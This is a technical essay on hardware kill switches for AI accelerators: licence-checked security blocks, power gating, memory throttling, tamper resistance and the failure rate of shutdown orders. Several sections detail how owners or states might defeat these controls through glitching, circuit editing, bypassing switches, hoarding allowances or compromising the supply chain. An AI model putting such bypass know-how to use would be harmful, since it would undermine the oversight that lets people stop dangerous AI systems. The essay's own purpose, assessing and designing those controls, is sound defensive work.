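### Intel's anti-theft lock

Intel once sold a laptop lock, Anti-Theft Technology, that combined a command with a deadman timer. According to a 2011 Intel brief for second-generation Core processors, an administrator could send a missing laptop a "poison pill", which hid data needed to unlock its encrypted drive. The laptop could also lock itself when a local timer ran out or when it missed its connections to a server. It then stayed locked until somebody entered a reactivation code.

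Sony told its customers that a lock command took effect the next time the laptop went online and synchronised with the service. If a thief kept the laptop offline, the timer locked it after a number of days the owner had chosen.

Sometimes the timer locked out a lawful owner. WinMagic's *Intel AT was enabled; Device has since been re-imaged*, a support page from an encryption company, describes a customer who replaced all the software on a laptop without first turning the lock off. The new software was not set up to contact the server, but the timer was still running in the laptop's start-up firmware. When the timer ran out, the laptop began locking every ten minutes.

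A different problem arose when the service closed, which Intel says happened on 31 March 2015, with support ending on 31 December. A user called aalat1 later asked on Intel's forum for a passphrase for a Sony laptop that held encrypted files, and said that the security company McAfee no longer supported the lock. Intel suggested checking with McAfee. A single forum post is weak evidence of how often this happened, but an AI chip with a deadman design would likewise depend on somebody issuing licences for as long as the chip was in use.

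An AI chip's lock has to be much harder to remove than a laptop's, because the chip's owner may be the person the authority needs to stop, whereas laptop owners wanted the lock to work.

### How Petrie's embedded off-switch works

Petrie calls the thousands of small circuits in his design security blocks. Each performs a small task that the chip cannot do without, and has its own licence check:

1. The block generates a nonce, which is a random number used once. Petrie's example is 128 bits long.
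2. The chip sends the nonce to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring, and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds the amount on the licence to its usage allowance.
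6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip's logic.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so unplugging the server cancels whatever was left. An authority with the data centre's cooperation could therefore turn a brief power cut into a lasting shutdown by refusing to issue new licences.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. It also prevents stockpiling, because nobody can sign a licence for a random number that the block has not yet generated. Petrie's earlier firmware design is weaker against stockpiling because it uses numbered licences, which an owner could save and use after the authority stops issuing them.

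A new nonce could in theory match an old one for which the owner still has a licence. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use. That makes 3.65 trillion licences, although the paper gives 36 trillion. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁶, compared with the paper's 1 in 10²⁵. Both are negligible, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

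The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds only about 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks on an H100 would need

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent of the chip

This is close to the 0.8 per cent that power switches on the matrix and vector units would add in Xue and Huang's layout.

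Nonces have to leave the chip, which may worry the operators of air-gapped data centres. Petrie estimates that each chip would output about 10 kB per licence request. If a saboteur had replaced the random numbers with stolen data, 10,000 chips requesting licences twice a day could leak 200 MB a day. At that rate, leaking the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 80 days.

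Random nonces also make it hard for the authority to tell chips apart. The blocks contain no secret key, so they cannot sign a nonce to prove which chip it came from. The owner of 1,000 registered accelerators could submit nonces from stolen chips instead. If the authority issued only enough licences for 1,000 chips, no more than 1,000 could run at once, but they might not be the registered ones.

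Some of Petrie's alternative blocks would solve this problem. One type combines a permanent block number with a count of the licences it has used, so each licence fits only one block. It records each licence in an antifuse, a memory element that the chip can write only once, so five years of daily licences would use about 1,800 antifuses. Another type shares a secret key with the authority.

Another type of block needs no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 selected by the nonce. Petrie allows for about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. Guessing the rest of a licence would then take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt per second. Daily licences would expose nearly all the bits, so this type needs monthly ones. Petrie suggests putting several types on the same chip so that one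 flaw does not defeat them all. The monthly blocks would not delay a shutdown, because the chip would already have stopped when the licences for its daily blocks ran out.

### The licence period sets the stopping time

When the authority stops issuing licences, each chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. If a licence lasts for time P and renewals are spread evenly, a busy chip runs for another P/2 on average and P at most.

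Petrie does not settle on one licence period. The nonce calculation uses half a day and the antifuse estimate uses a day, but Petrie advises making licences last for days in case the network fails. The firmware design's example licence lasts 6.6 days on the TPU-like chip described earlier.

The table shows how much 10,000 of these TPU-like chips could still compute after the last renewal. It compares this with 10²⁵ operations, the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The figures are upper limits because they assume every matrix unit works at full speed, which real training does not achieve.

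| Licence period | Average time until a chip stops | Most that 10,000 chips could still compute, as a share of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.2% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 2% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 4% |
| 6.6 days | 3.3 days | 26% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 119% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 357% |

A day's delay would be acceptable if the authority wanted to prevent a training run that takes months. Monthly licences could let the run finish. For an AI agent that was already attacking other computers, even an hour might be too long.

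With licences like these, it hardly matters how fast the power switches open. A chip with daily licences runs for another 12 hours on average after renewals stop. Replacing switches that open in a microsecond with a mechanism that takes a second would lengthen this by about 0.002 per cent.

Very short licences would make lawful chips less reliable, because a brief network failure could stop them. Petrie therefore favours longer licences, which leave time to restore contact by satellite or to deliver licences on storage devices. But a chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, so one that can keep running through a two-day network failure can also run for two days after the authority has refused permission.

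Shorter licences also mean more work for the authority. With Petrie's million chips and 1,000 blocks per chip, renewing each block's licence twice a day would require about 23,000 signatures per second, and renewing it hourly would require about 280,000. A single signature could cover all the nonces from one chip, but each block would then need extra logic to confirm that its own nonce was included.

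Because the allowance counts operations instead of hours, an owner could also leave chips switched on but idle, build up their allowances and use them after a shutdown order. Petrie and colleagues noted this risk for cycle counters in their 2024 report and suggested requiring usage reports. A secure clock with its own battery would also solve the problem, because the licence could then expire on a fixed date.

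To stop chips within seconds, the authority would also need a live "off" command. A signed order could set the allowance of every online chip to zero, and the rest would stop when their licences expired. The order would have to include a fresh nonce from the chip, or an intruder could save an old order and reuse it to shut down lawful chips. The switches would probably not be the slowest step. In Ma and Forzani's throttling design, the circuits change setting in one clock cycle, and they expect the cryptographic check to cause most of the delay.

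### Cutting the supply

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into a meter, a licence and a throttling action, which limits or removes the chip's ability to compute when it has no valid licence. This action could cut the power supply, halt some essential logic or slow the chip.

An engineer could make a deadman design based on power gating by adding a usage allowance to the fixed circuit that controls the off-switch's latch. When the allowance reached zero, the latch would hold the power switches open, cutting the supply.

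Cutting power to the matrix and vector units stops all useful AI work, but it also stops every other job that needs those units. It erases the data they hold, so if a licence arrived an hour late, the owner would have to restart from the last checkpoint. To avoid this, the controller could stop only the clocks when the licence expired, which would preserve the data, and cut the power after a grace period.

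The licence check is separate from the power switches, so someone who can force the enable signal does not need a licence. A single check controlling all the switches would also be a single point of failure.

Even if each group of switches had its own check, an attacker might have to defeat only one check in twenty, because the switches work in parallel and a few of them might carry enough current to run the chip. If an attacker closed only 5 per cent of the switches in the example chip, the voltage drop across them at full current would be 160 mV, a fifth of the supply voltage. The drop would be smaller at a slower clock speed, and the chip might well run. In Craig and colleagues' simulation of AMD's Bulldozer core, 5 per cent of the switch width was almost enough for a demanding calculation.

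A designer could prevent this by splitting the switched rail into many separate sections, each with its own switches and check. An attacker who powered one section would gain only that section's circuits. But the sections could no longer share current, so each would need switches large enough for its own heaviest load. Each would also need isolation cells at its edges.

### Halting the logic

Petrie's blocks are much harder to separate from the functions they control, because each block does part of the chip's work. In the simplest example, the block directs packets of data left or right according to the first bit of their address, so removing it would also remove this routing. An attacker would have to disable the licence check while leaving the routing circuit beside it intact, and do so in thousands of places.

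Each block still has an internal signal that indicates to the routing circuit whether any allowance remains, and an attacker could free the block by forcing that signal. The main advantage over a power switch is therefore that an attacker has to defeat more separate checks. Petrie also suggests placing the security transistors right next to the working ones and giving each block several counters, so that a single change would not be enough.

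The redundant blocks help the authority only if they are in the right places. Petrie writes in one passage that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that getting past most of them would be enough. The true number depends on the layout. Chipmakers already sell accelerators with some faulty units turned off, so an attacker might settle for the part of the chip they had freed. Putting blocks on data paths that all the units share would make a partly freed chip much less useful.

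If the blocks cover every useful path, halting them stops the chip as completely as cutting its power. The chip stays powered, so it keeps leaking current, but its data can survive. When a licence is late, blocks that make the data wait allow the job to continue once the licence arrives, but blocks that let wrong results through may ruin the job before anyone notices.

Having so many blocks also makes a false stop more likely. If each chip has 10,000 blocks, and each block has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly staying shut during its lifetime, about 1 per cent of chips would be disabled. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could prevent lawful use, but expects the testing methods chipmakers already use for other repeated circuits to control the risk.

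### Reducing the speed

In a July 2026 study, Ma and Forzani propose circuits that slow language models down by restricting the GPU's memory system. They object that a full shutdown disables harmless work along with the AI model, and suits only threats that are certain and severe. They tested the circuits on a simulated A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

A language model works in two phases. In prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Three of the four proposed restrictions act on the L2 cache, an on-chip memory that all the GPU's cores use. The fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller memory inside each core. The table shows how much speed is lost at each restriction's strongest setting and how many flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each) the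 restriction adds.

| Restriction | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 capacity cut to one-eighth | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate cut to one-eighth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% | 0 |

The circuits are small because they resemble mechanisms that processors already have. For example, Intel processors can reserve parts of a cache for important programs, and the L2 capacity restriction blocks off parts of the cache in a similar way. The restriction takes about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, because data already in the blocked parts stays usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock rate this is 57 µs, although the paper gives about 50 ms.

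An off-switch would need to combine restrictions, because a single one would be easy to work around. Increasing only the L2 delay would leave prefill at 97 per cent of its speed. Training would probably slow just as little, since it relies on similar large matrix multiplications, but Ma and Forzani did not simulate it. An operator could also weaken the effect on decode by handling more requests at once. In the simulations, the L2 delay mattered most for small batches and the other three restrictions for large ones, with the changeover between 512 and 1,024 tokens processed together. Most pairs of restrictions slowed the model by less than their separate effects would suggest, because one bottleneck masked the effect of the other, but a smaller L2 cache and slower main memory together slowed prefill by more than expected.

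After an 80 per cent cut in speed, 10,000 chips can still do as much as 2,000 unrestricted ones. Under the 1 per cent limit in the RAND proposal, they would match only 100. If training slowed by the same 80 per cent, a run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 of the TPU-like chips would take 126 days instead of 25. Ma and Forzani argue that the delay would give time for an investigation and could also force an AI system to switch to a weaker model.

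In tests, the L2 restrictions slowed six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics workloads, far less than they slowed the targeted model. The shared-memory restriction was also mostly selective, but it slowed a physics-style simulation that relies on the same memory. Turning off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything.

This selectivity depends on the type of program, not on how dangerous it is, so a hospital's language model would slow down as much as a harmful one on the same chip.

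The speed limits are also easy to separate from the licence check, which Ma and Forzani leave to other designs, including Petrie's. One signal selects how severe the restriction is. Ma and Forzani assume that neither software nor an intruder can change this signal, but anyone who could force it back to its normal setting would restore the chip's full speed.

### Choosing between them

| What the licence controls | How completely AI work stops | Effect on lawful work | Separating the check from what it controls |
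|---|---|---|---|
| Supply (power switches) | Completely, if the matrix and vector units lose power | Every job on those units stops and loses its data | Easy with one enable signal, harder with many separate rails |
| Logic (Petrie's blocks) | Completely, if the blocks cover every useful path | Every job stops, but the data can survive | Hard, because thousands of blocks each have their own check |
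| Speed (memory restrictions) | Up to 80% slower in simulated inference | Language models slow down most, other programs less | Easy, if one signal sets the limit |

Petrie's blocks suit an expiring licence best. A deadman design has to work against an owner who wants to keep the chip running, so it matters most that the check is hard to remove. Power switches would add little, because their speed does not matter when the licence lasts a day, and a chip that cannot route its data is already useless.

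Power switches would be more useful for a live command in a data centre whose operator cooperates, because the main danger there may be the AI model's own software, which cannot restore a missing voltage. Speed limits suit cases where the evidence of danger is weaker and the authority is not yet ready to stop lawful users completely.

A chip could also use these methods in sequence. When its licence expired, it might run at a fifth of its speed for a day before halting. This would give a lawful owner time to fix a missed renewal, while an owner who defied the authority would gain less than five hours' worth of full-speed computing.

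Petrie and colleagues also propose softening the expiry by letting an unlicensed chip keep doing some kinds of work. It could run in clusters too small to be dangerous, or run programs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a specific model with its safeguards in place. If the authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that only serve users might never need a licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. This would greatly reduce the harm from a false stop, but the off-switch could no longer stop the approved models. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release, and an approval that could not be revoked would still be in force.

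### How close these designs are to use

None of the three options is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", its category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It gives remote disablement through licences the same technical rating, and calls it politically speculative because many states would not accept another party being able to turn off their chips. Power gating is an established technology, but a licence-controlled version would need a secure licence check, which still has to be built and tested.

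After that, the new chips would have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding security hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would stop being useful for the most advanced AI development another 2.7 to 3.9 years later, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. This assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. If growth slows, the older chips will stay useful for longer, and they will keep running without a licence unless their manufacturers can add a licence requirement through firmware.

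## What someone with physical possession of the chip could do

Signatures and licences control what enters a chip through its ordinary connections. But someone who has the chip in a laboratory can measure it, disturb its power supply, open its package and alter its circuits. Secure boot and attestation do little to prevent this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the RAND report's statement that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

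### Degrees of protection

People often call hardware "tamper-proof" when they mean something weaker. O'Gara and colleagues define four terms:

- Tamper-proof measures make tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given the attackers' skills and budgets.
- Tamper-resistant measures make tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers but not for all of them.
- Tamper-evident measures do not prevent tampering, but they let an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply.
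- Tamper-respondent measures act when they detect tampering, for example by deleting the chip's keys.

By these definitions, a power switch could be tamper-proof if the only attackers considered are smugglers, but only tamper-resistant if they also include a government laboratory.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody later inspects the chip and the attacker cares about being caught. Inspection is unlikely if smugglers have hidden the chip. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three levels of attacker. Attackers at the first level spend little and are very afraid of discovery. Those at the second spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. Those at the third spend heavily and do not mind being discovered, so tamper evidence would not deter them.

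### Who might attack, and how many chips they need

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers into three levels.

| Attacker | What they could realistically do | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Mostly software attacks, such as changing poorly protected firmware or exploiting flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
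| Well-funded non-state group | Physical attacks on selected chips, with equipment that anyone can buy | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| State | Altering or fully reverse-engineering chips in specialised laboratories, or planting a weakness during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

The survey compares the standard for states to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating but cannot physically prevent it. The cost standard makes sense for a company that could get a licence by following the rules. A group that no authority would ever license would instead compare the cost of unlocking chips with the cost of getting computing power some other way.

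Petrie designs mainly against a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. His harder case is a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture them and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

In both cases, Petrie's goal is to stop the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. An attacker who spends months freeing one chip gains very little. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 of the TPU-like chips need at least 25 days for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a single chip would need nearly 700 years. That chip could still run an existing model that fits in its memory, and an off-switch that meets Petrie's goal might not prevent this.

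An attacker with a billion dollars who buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each has $70,000 left to unlock each one, so the need for expensive equipment does not by itself rule out an attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for states. This argument is convincing if each chip needs thousands of alterations, but much less so if it needs only one.

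### Recent findings on data-centre hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the protected areas that server processors provide for confidential programs. SecurityWeek reported that it defeats the latest protections from Intel and AMD. It also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, which relies on those processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could extract private signing keys even with AMD's extra memory protection turned on. It also reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research.

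Intel (2025) responded to the finding by repeating that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations, for the same reason.

TEE.fail means that a regulator could not rely on attestation alone to confirm that chips held by an adversary had shut down, though it does not give anyone control of a power switch. The manufacturers' response also suggests that the regulator could not assume that existing security features cover this case. It would have to require resistance to physical attack, and chipmakers would have to design and test for it.

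### Whether a power switch is easy to protect

A power switch does no computing, so if an attacker bypasses it, the circuits it supplies work normally. The million or so transistors in the switch also share a few control wires, so an attacker can target those wires instead of the individual transistors.

Intel bypassed the power gates in its desktop Skylake processors by joining wiring outside the die. In the laptop package that Haj Yahya and colleagues describe, the permanent supply and the four switched rails, one for each core, extend separately from the die into the package. The desktop package joins all five together. The firmware reads a fuse on the die to identify which version it is running on. An authority therefore could not tell from the die's design alone whether the switches worked, and would have to test the finished product.

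Intel made this change while manufacturing the package, which is much easier than modifying a finished accelerator. But finished hardware does get modified on a large scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Ordinary factory equipment can handle the parts of a graphics card, so a weakness at the card level could be exploited on thousands of units.

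The best argument for power switches is that they are inside the die, and a designer can keep the switched rail there too. Intel's bypass was possible only because the switched rails reached the package. If they had not, a bypass would have to run through the die itself. In the example chip, it would need to carry up to 1,250 A with a resistance of a few millionths of an ohm. A slower chip would need less current, but tools that alter individual wires could hardly build such a path.

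Keeping the rail inside the die would make the capacitors in the package less effective at steadying a block's voltage, because they could reach the block only through the resistance of the switches. The designer would need more capacitors on the die or a larger voltage margin, which would add to the loss of speed described earlier.

The control wires would remain the weak point, because they carry only a signal and almost no current. A designer could put the latch close to the switches and divide the switched rail into separately checked sections, which would bring the design closer to Petrie's thousands of blocks. Petrie argues that his blocks reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

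The table gives a rough idea of the difference. It assumes that each alteration takes one hour of machine time and succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and that a single failure ruins the chip. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Alterations needed per chip | Machine time for 10,000 chips | Chance that a chip survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 years | 99.9% |
| 20 | 23 years | 98% |
| 5,000 | 5,700 years | 0.7% |

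An attacker with 23 machines could alter 10,000 chips in about a year, even if each chip had 20 separately controlled sections. Doing the same to chips with 5,000 blocks each, as in Petrie's approach, would be infeasible and would ruin nearly all of them. Dividing the power supply into a few sections therefore helps much less than Petrie's approach. Petrie's approach loses this advantage if the blocks share a flaw that lets an attacker bypass all of them in the same way without altering any.

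Using a small number of checks also lets the designer protect each one heavily. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses doubt that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Even if each block needed three times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. The extra design work and power consumption could be a greater obstacle than the area.

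### Classes of attack and their countermeasures

Petrie lists the main ways someone might attack an off-switch on the chip, along with possible defences. Most of them apply to power switches too.

| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Glitching | Disturb a circuit briefly so that it makes a mistake during a security check | Many separate checks at random times, and detectors that cancel the remaining allowance |
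| Circuit editing | Change the wiring of a finished chip | Many blocks, security transistors beside essential ones, hard-to-reach locations and secure enclosures |
| Secret extraction | Read a key directly, or work it out from the chip's power use or emissions | Storing only public keys, or giving every block a different secret |
| Execution bypass | Run programs only on parts of the chip that no check controls | Auditing the layout to make sure several checks cover every path |
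| Supply-chain compromise | Build in a weakness before the chip is sold | Auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips |

Glitching is usually unreliable, which protects a chip well if the attacker has to succeed thousands of times. A single controller for all the power switches is more exposed because the attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 worked, someone who tried once a second would succeed after about three hours on average. Making the controller wait a minute after each failure would extend this to about a week, but a thief may have months. The controller would therefore also need to detect the disturbance and respond to it, for example by keeping the switches open until the authority had examined the chip.

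The difficulty of editing a chip's circuits depends partly on their size. Petrie notes that the features of the most advanced chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. O'Gara and colleagues agree that smaller features and additional metal layers make it harder to find and alter a particular circuit, but they report that the tools are becoming cheaper and more capable. They suggest limiting the value of any successful attack by changing the design often. If a new generation of accelerators arrives every two years and fixes known weaknesses, attackers have to start again. Varying the design within a generation would also limit any one method to some of the chips.

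Secret extraction is the easiest of these threats to design out, because a controller that only checks signatures holds no secret. If the chip must also sign attestation reports, the designer has to protect its private key against measurement as well as direct reading.

A state's most serious option may be to compromise the supply chain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a weakness introduced during design, manufacture or packaging could affect every chip in a production run. A power switch would be an attractive target because a small change to its control logic could disable it completely.

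Petrie's remedy is to take apart and photograph a random sample. Suppose an attacker has altered 10,000 chips out of a million, or 1 per cent. If inspectors examine n chips, the chance that at least one of them is an altered chip is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 chips, this is 95 per cent. Destroying them would cost $9 million, which is affordable for a production run worth $30 billion. But the inspectors also have to recognise the alteration. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the complexity that hinders attackers also helps them hide changes from defenders.

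### Secure enclosures and tamper fuses

A designer can put the accelerator and its security processor in an enclosure that detects intrusion, instead of hardening every circuit. O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A fine mesh of wires around the hardware can sense a break, or a radio inside the enclosure can detect changes in how its signals reflect. Another approach derives a cryptographic key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure changes the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt the data it needs.

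When the enclosure detects an intrusion, the chip could delete a key that it needs to start up. Some commercial security modules already respond to tampering similarly. The chip could also blow fuses that disable it permanently, and researchers have considered ways to destroy the silicon. For these responses to work with power gating, the switches must stay open unless the controller closes them. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to keep the chip powered by destroying the controller.

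Petrie's main type of block is harder to combine with key deletion because it holds no secret key. Instead, a tamper sensor could reset the blocks' allowances to zero, so they would need new licences.

Most enclosures need power for their sensors, so an attacker could wait until the hardware was unplugged. To prevent this, O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or even a continuous power supply during shipping. Enclosures that derive their key from manufacturing variations can avoid the problem, because any damage done while the power is off still changes the key.

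AI accelerators are also unusually difficult to enclose. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and small controllers, whereas an accelerator produces hundreds of watts of heat or more. The enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in, and technicians still need to be able to replace failed parts. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested existing protections extensively on high-performance AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the designers of the enclosed security processor described earlier expect that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

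False alarms could make an enclosure expensive for honest owners. If vibration, heat or a faulty sensor triggered each enclosure once in 100 years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week, and each could interrupt a training job. If every alarm blew the fuses, the owner would lose $3 million of hardware a year, or 1 per cent of what all the chips cost. Deleting a key would do less harm, because the manufacturer could inspect the chip and install a new key.

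The best response therefore depends on how strong the evidence of tampering is. The chip could stop computing after a single unusual reading and delete its keys only if several different sensors detected tampering. But an attacker might then prevent the deletion by defeating just one sensor. Tamper fuses would be hardest to justify in a well-guarded data centre, where technicians open the equipment regularly.

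### How backside power delivery changes access

Chipmakers have traditionally put both the power and signal wiring on the front of the die, leaving the back as bare silicon. Infrared light passes through silicon, and Electronics360 describes the back as the clearest route for engineers who need to examine individual transistors. Attackers can use the same route. Backside power delivery blocks it by covering the back with metal.

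Semiconductor Engineering reports that Intel has begun making chips this way with its 18A process, with Samsung and TSMC to follow. TSMC's version, A16, is aimed at AI and other high-performance chips. In August, Li Jia (2026) reported on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that TSMC planned to start volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), a conference abstract, states that traditional optical methods, which are among the most important tools in chip failure analysis, will no longer work on these chips. Access from the front is also difficult, because most high-performance chips will have more than ten layers of metal on that side, with most of the local wiring at the bottom.

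These difficulties would also hinder someone trying to find and alter a power switch's control wires, but they will probably diminish. Chipmakers have to diagnose faults in their own products, so they are developing replacement methods. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* (2025) reports that a heat-based method located defects in A16 devices. Semiconductor Engineering reports that researchers at NVIDIA and the equipment maker Sigray are investigating X-rays. Well-equipped state laboratories will probably acquire such methods too, while smaller groups may have to wait until the equipment is cheaper.

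Knowledge of the design may therefore become more valuable. The 2026 abstract proposes using a chip's design and test data to choose where to look. A thief would not normally have this data, but a state involved in making the chip might. An authority would need to keep the data secret from attackers while giving it to the inspectors who check for hidden changes, because metal on the back of the chip blocks their view too.

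## How likely the cut is to work when ordered

Even if nobody tampers with a chip, its off-switch may fail because of a defect, a software error or a lost message. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare AI off-switches to the emergency shutdown equipment in refineries and chemical plants, which may sit unused for years and then has to work at once. The methods safety engineers use to estimate how often such equipment fails can also show where an off-switch based on power gating is weak.

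### Failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety system does not work when it is needed. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, distinguishes safe failures, which may stop a plant needlessly, from dangerous ones, which may prevent it from stopping. By this definition, a power switch that sticks open is a safe failure because the chip stays off, while one that sticks closed is dangerous because the chip stays on.

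Dangerous failures can stay hidden because the plant, or the chip, goes on working normally. The probability that one has occurred therefore rises until a test reveals it. If dangerous failures occur at a constant low rate λ, and a test at regular intervals T finds them all, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

PFD = λ × T / 2

Suppose an off-switch develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 1,000 years on average. With a test every year, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.05 per cent. If nobody tests it during a five-year working life, its average PFD rises to 0.25 per cent.

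The industry groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs). According to Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a SIL 1 system may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands. A SIL 3 system may fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands, and SIL 4 is ten times stricter than SIL 3.

### The links between an order and a stopped chip

A shutdown order passes through several links, and a failure in any of them can leave the chip running. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook for the Norwegian oil industry, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) insist on assessing the whole path, from the sensors through the control logic to the device that acts. The table shows such an assessment for an off-switch, using invented probabilities.

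| Link | Example of a failure | Assumed chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The authority does not recognise the danger in time | 10% |
| Authentication | The chip rejects a genuine order | 0.1% |
| Delivery | The order does not reach the chip | 2% |
| Power controller | A firmware error leaves the enable signal unchanged | 0.1% |
| Power switches | Too many switches stick closed | 0.01% |
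| Confirmation | The authority wrongly believes that the chip has stopped | Not included, because it affects only what happens next |

The whole chain works only if every link does, so its chance of success is

0.90 × 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.9999 = 88.0 per cent

The order therefore fails 12.0 per cent of the time, mostly because of failed decisions. Perfect power switches would still leave the figure at 12.0 per cent, to one decimal place, but halving the chance of a failed decision would reduce it to 7.1 per cent.

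In industrial plants, the least reliable part of a shutdown system is often the valve or other device that carries out the shutdown. exida's *Back to Basics 16* notes that this device may reach only SIL 1 even when the electronic controller has a much better rating. In an AI off-switch, the transistors may well be more reliable than the people and networks that must deliver the order. With a deadman design, a lost message stops the chip after a delay set by the licence period, but the authority still has to decide to withhold the licence.

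### Why parallel switches are better at staying on

Many switches in parallel make the supply very reliable while the chip is working. If one switch sticks open, its neighbours can carry much of its current, according to Mu, Wang and colleagues in *Testing Methods for Detecting Stuck-open Power Switches in Coarse-Grain MTCMOS Designs*. But this arrangement also makes the supply harder to cut, because every switch that sticks closed still supplies current.

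A single stuck-closed fault does no harm in the example chip, where a million switches of 8 Ω each have a combined resistance of 8 µΩ. If 1 per cent of them stick closed, however, 10,000 paths remain and the resistance is

8 Ω ÷ 10,000 = 800 µΩ

At full load, the chip draws 1,250 A at 0.8 V, so it behaves roughly like a resistor of 0.8 ÷ 1,250 = 640 µΩ. The stuck switches and the chip then share the supply voltage in proportion to their resistances, and the switched rail falls to

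0.8 V × 640 ÷ (640 + 800) = 0.36 V

This voltage is probably too low for the logic to work. But if the chip slows down enough that at 0.8 V it would draw only 30 per cent of its normal current, its resistance is about 2,130 µΩ and the rail stays near 0.58 V. Some processors run at 0.6 V, just above that, so the chip might still run slowly.

| Switches stuck closed | Resistance of the stuck switches | Rail voltage at full load | Rail voltage at 30% load |
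|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 Ω | Less than 0.001 V | Less than 0.001 V |
| 0.1% | 8,000 µΩ | 0.06 V | 0.17 V |
| 1% | 800 µΩ | 0.36 V | 0.58 V |
| 5% | 160 µΩ | 0.64 V | 0.74 V |

These estimates treat the chip and the switches as fixed resistors. A real chip's current depends on its clock rate, temperature and workload, and does not fall in exact proportion to the voltage. Each further rise in the voltage across a transistor also adds less current, so the rail might fall further than the table shows. With 1 per cent of the switches stuck and the chip at 30 per cent load, each stuck switch would carry about 27 mA, some 22 times its normal current, and might burn out. If the stuck switches were all in one corner of the die, the circuits there could keep nearly their full voltage while the rest of the chip stopped.

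Separate random defects are unlikely to affect 10,000 switches at once. A fault in the control wiring is a more plausible cause of such a widespread failure, because one wire often controls many switches. If the switches receive the command along a chain, as in Intel's Skylake processors, a break could leave all the switches beyond it closed.

### Two layers of switches

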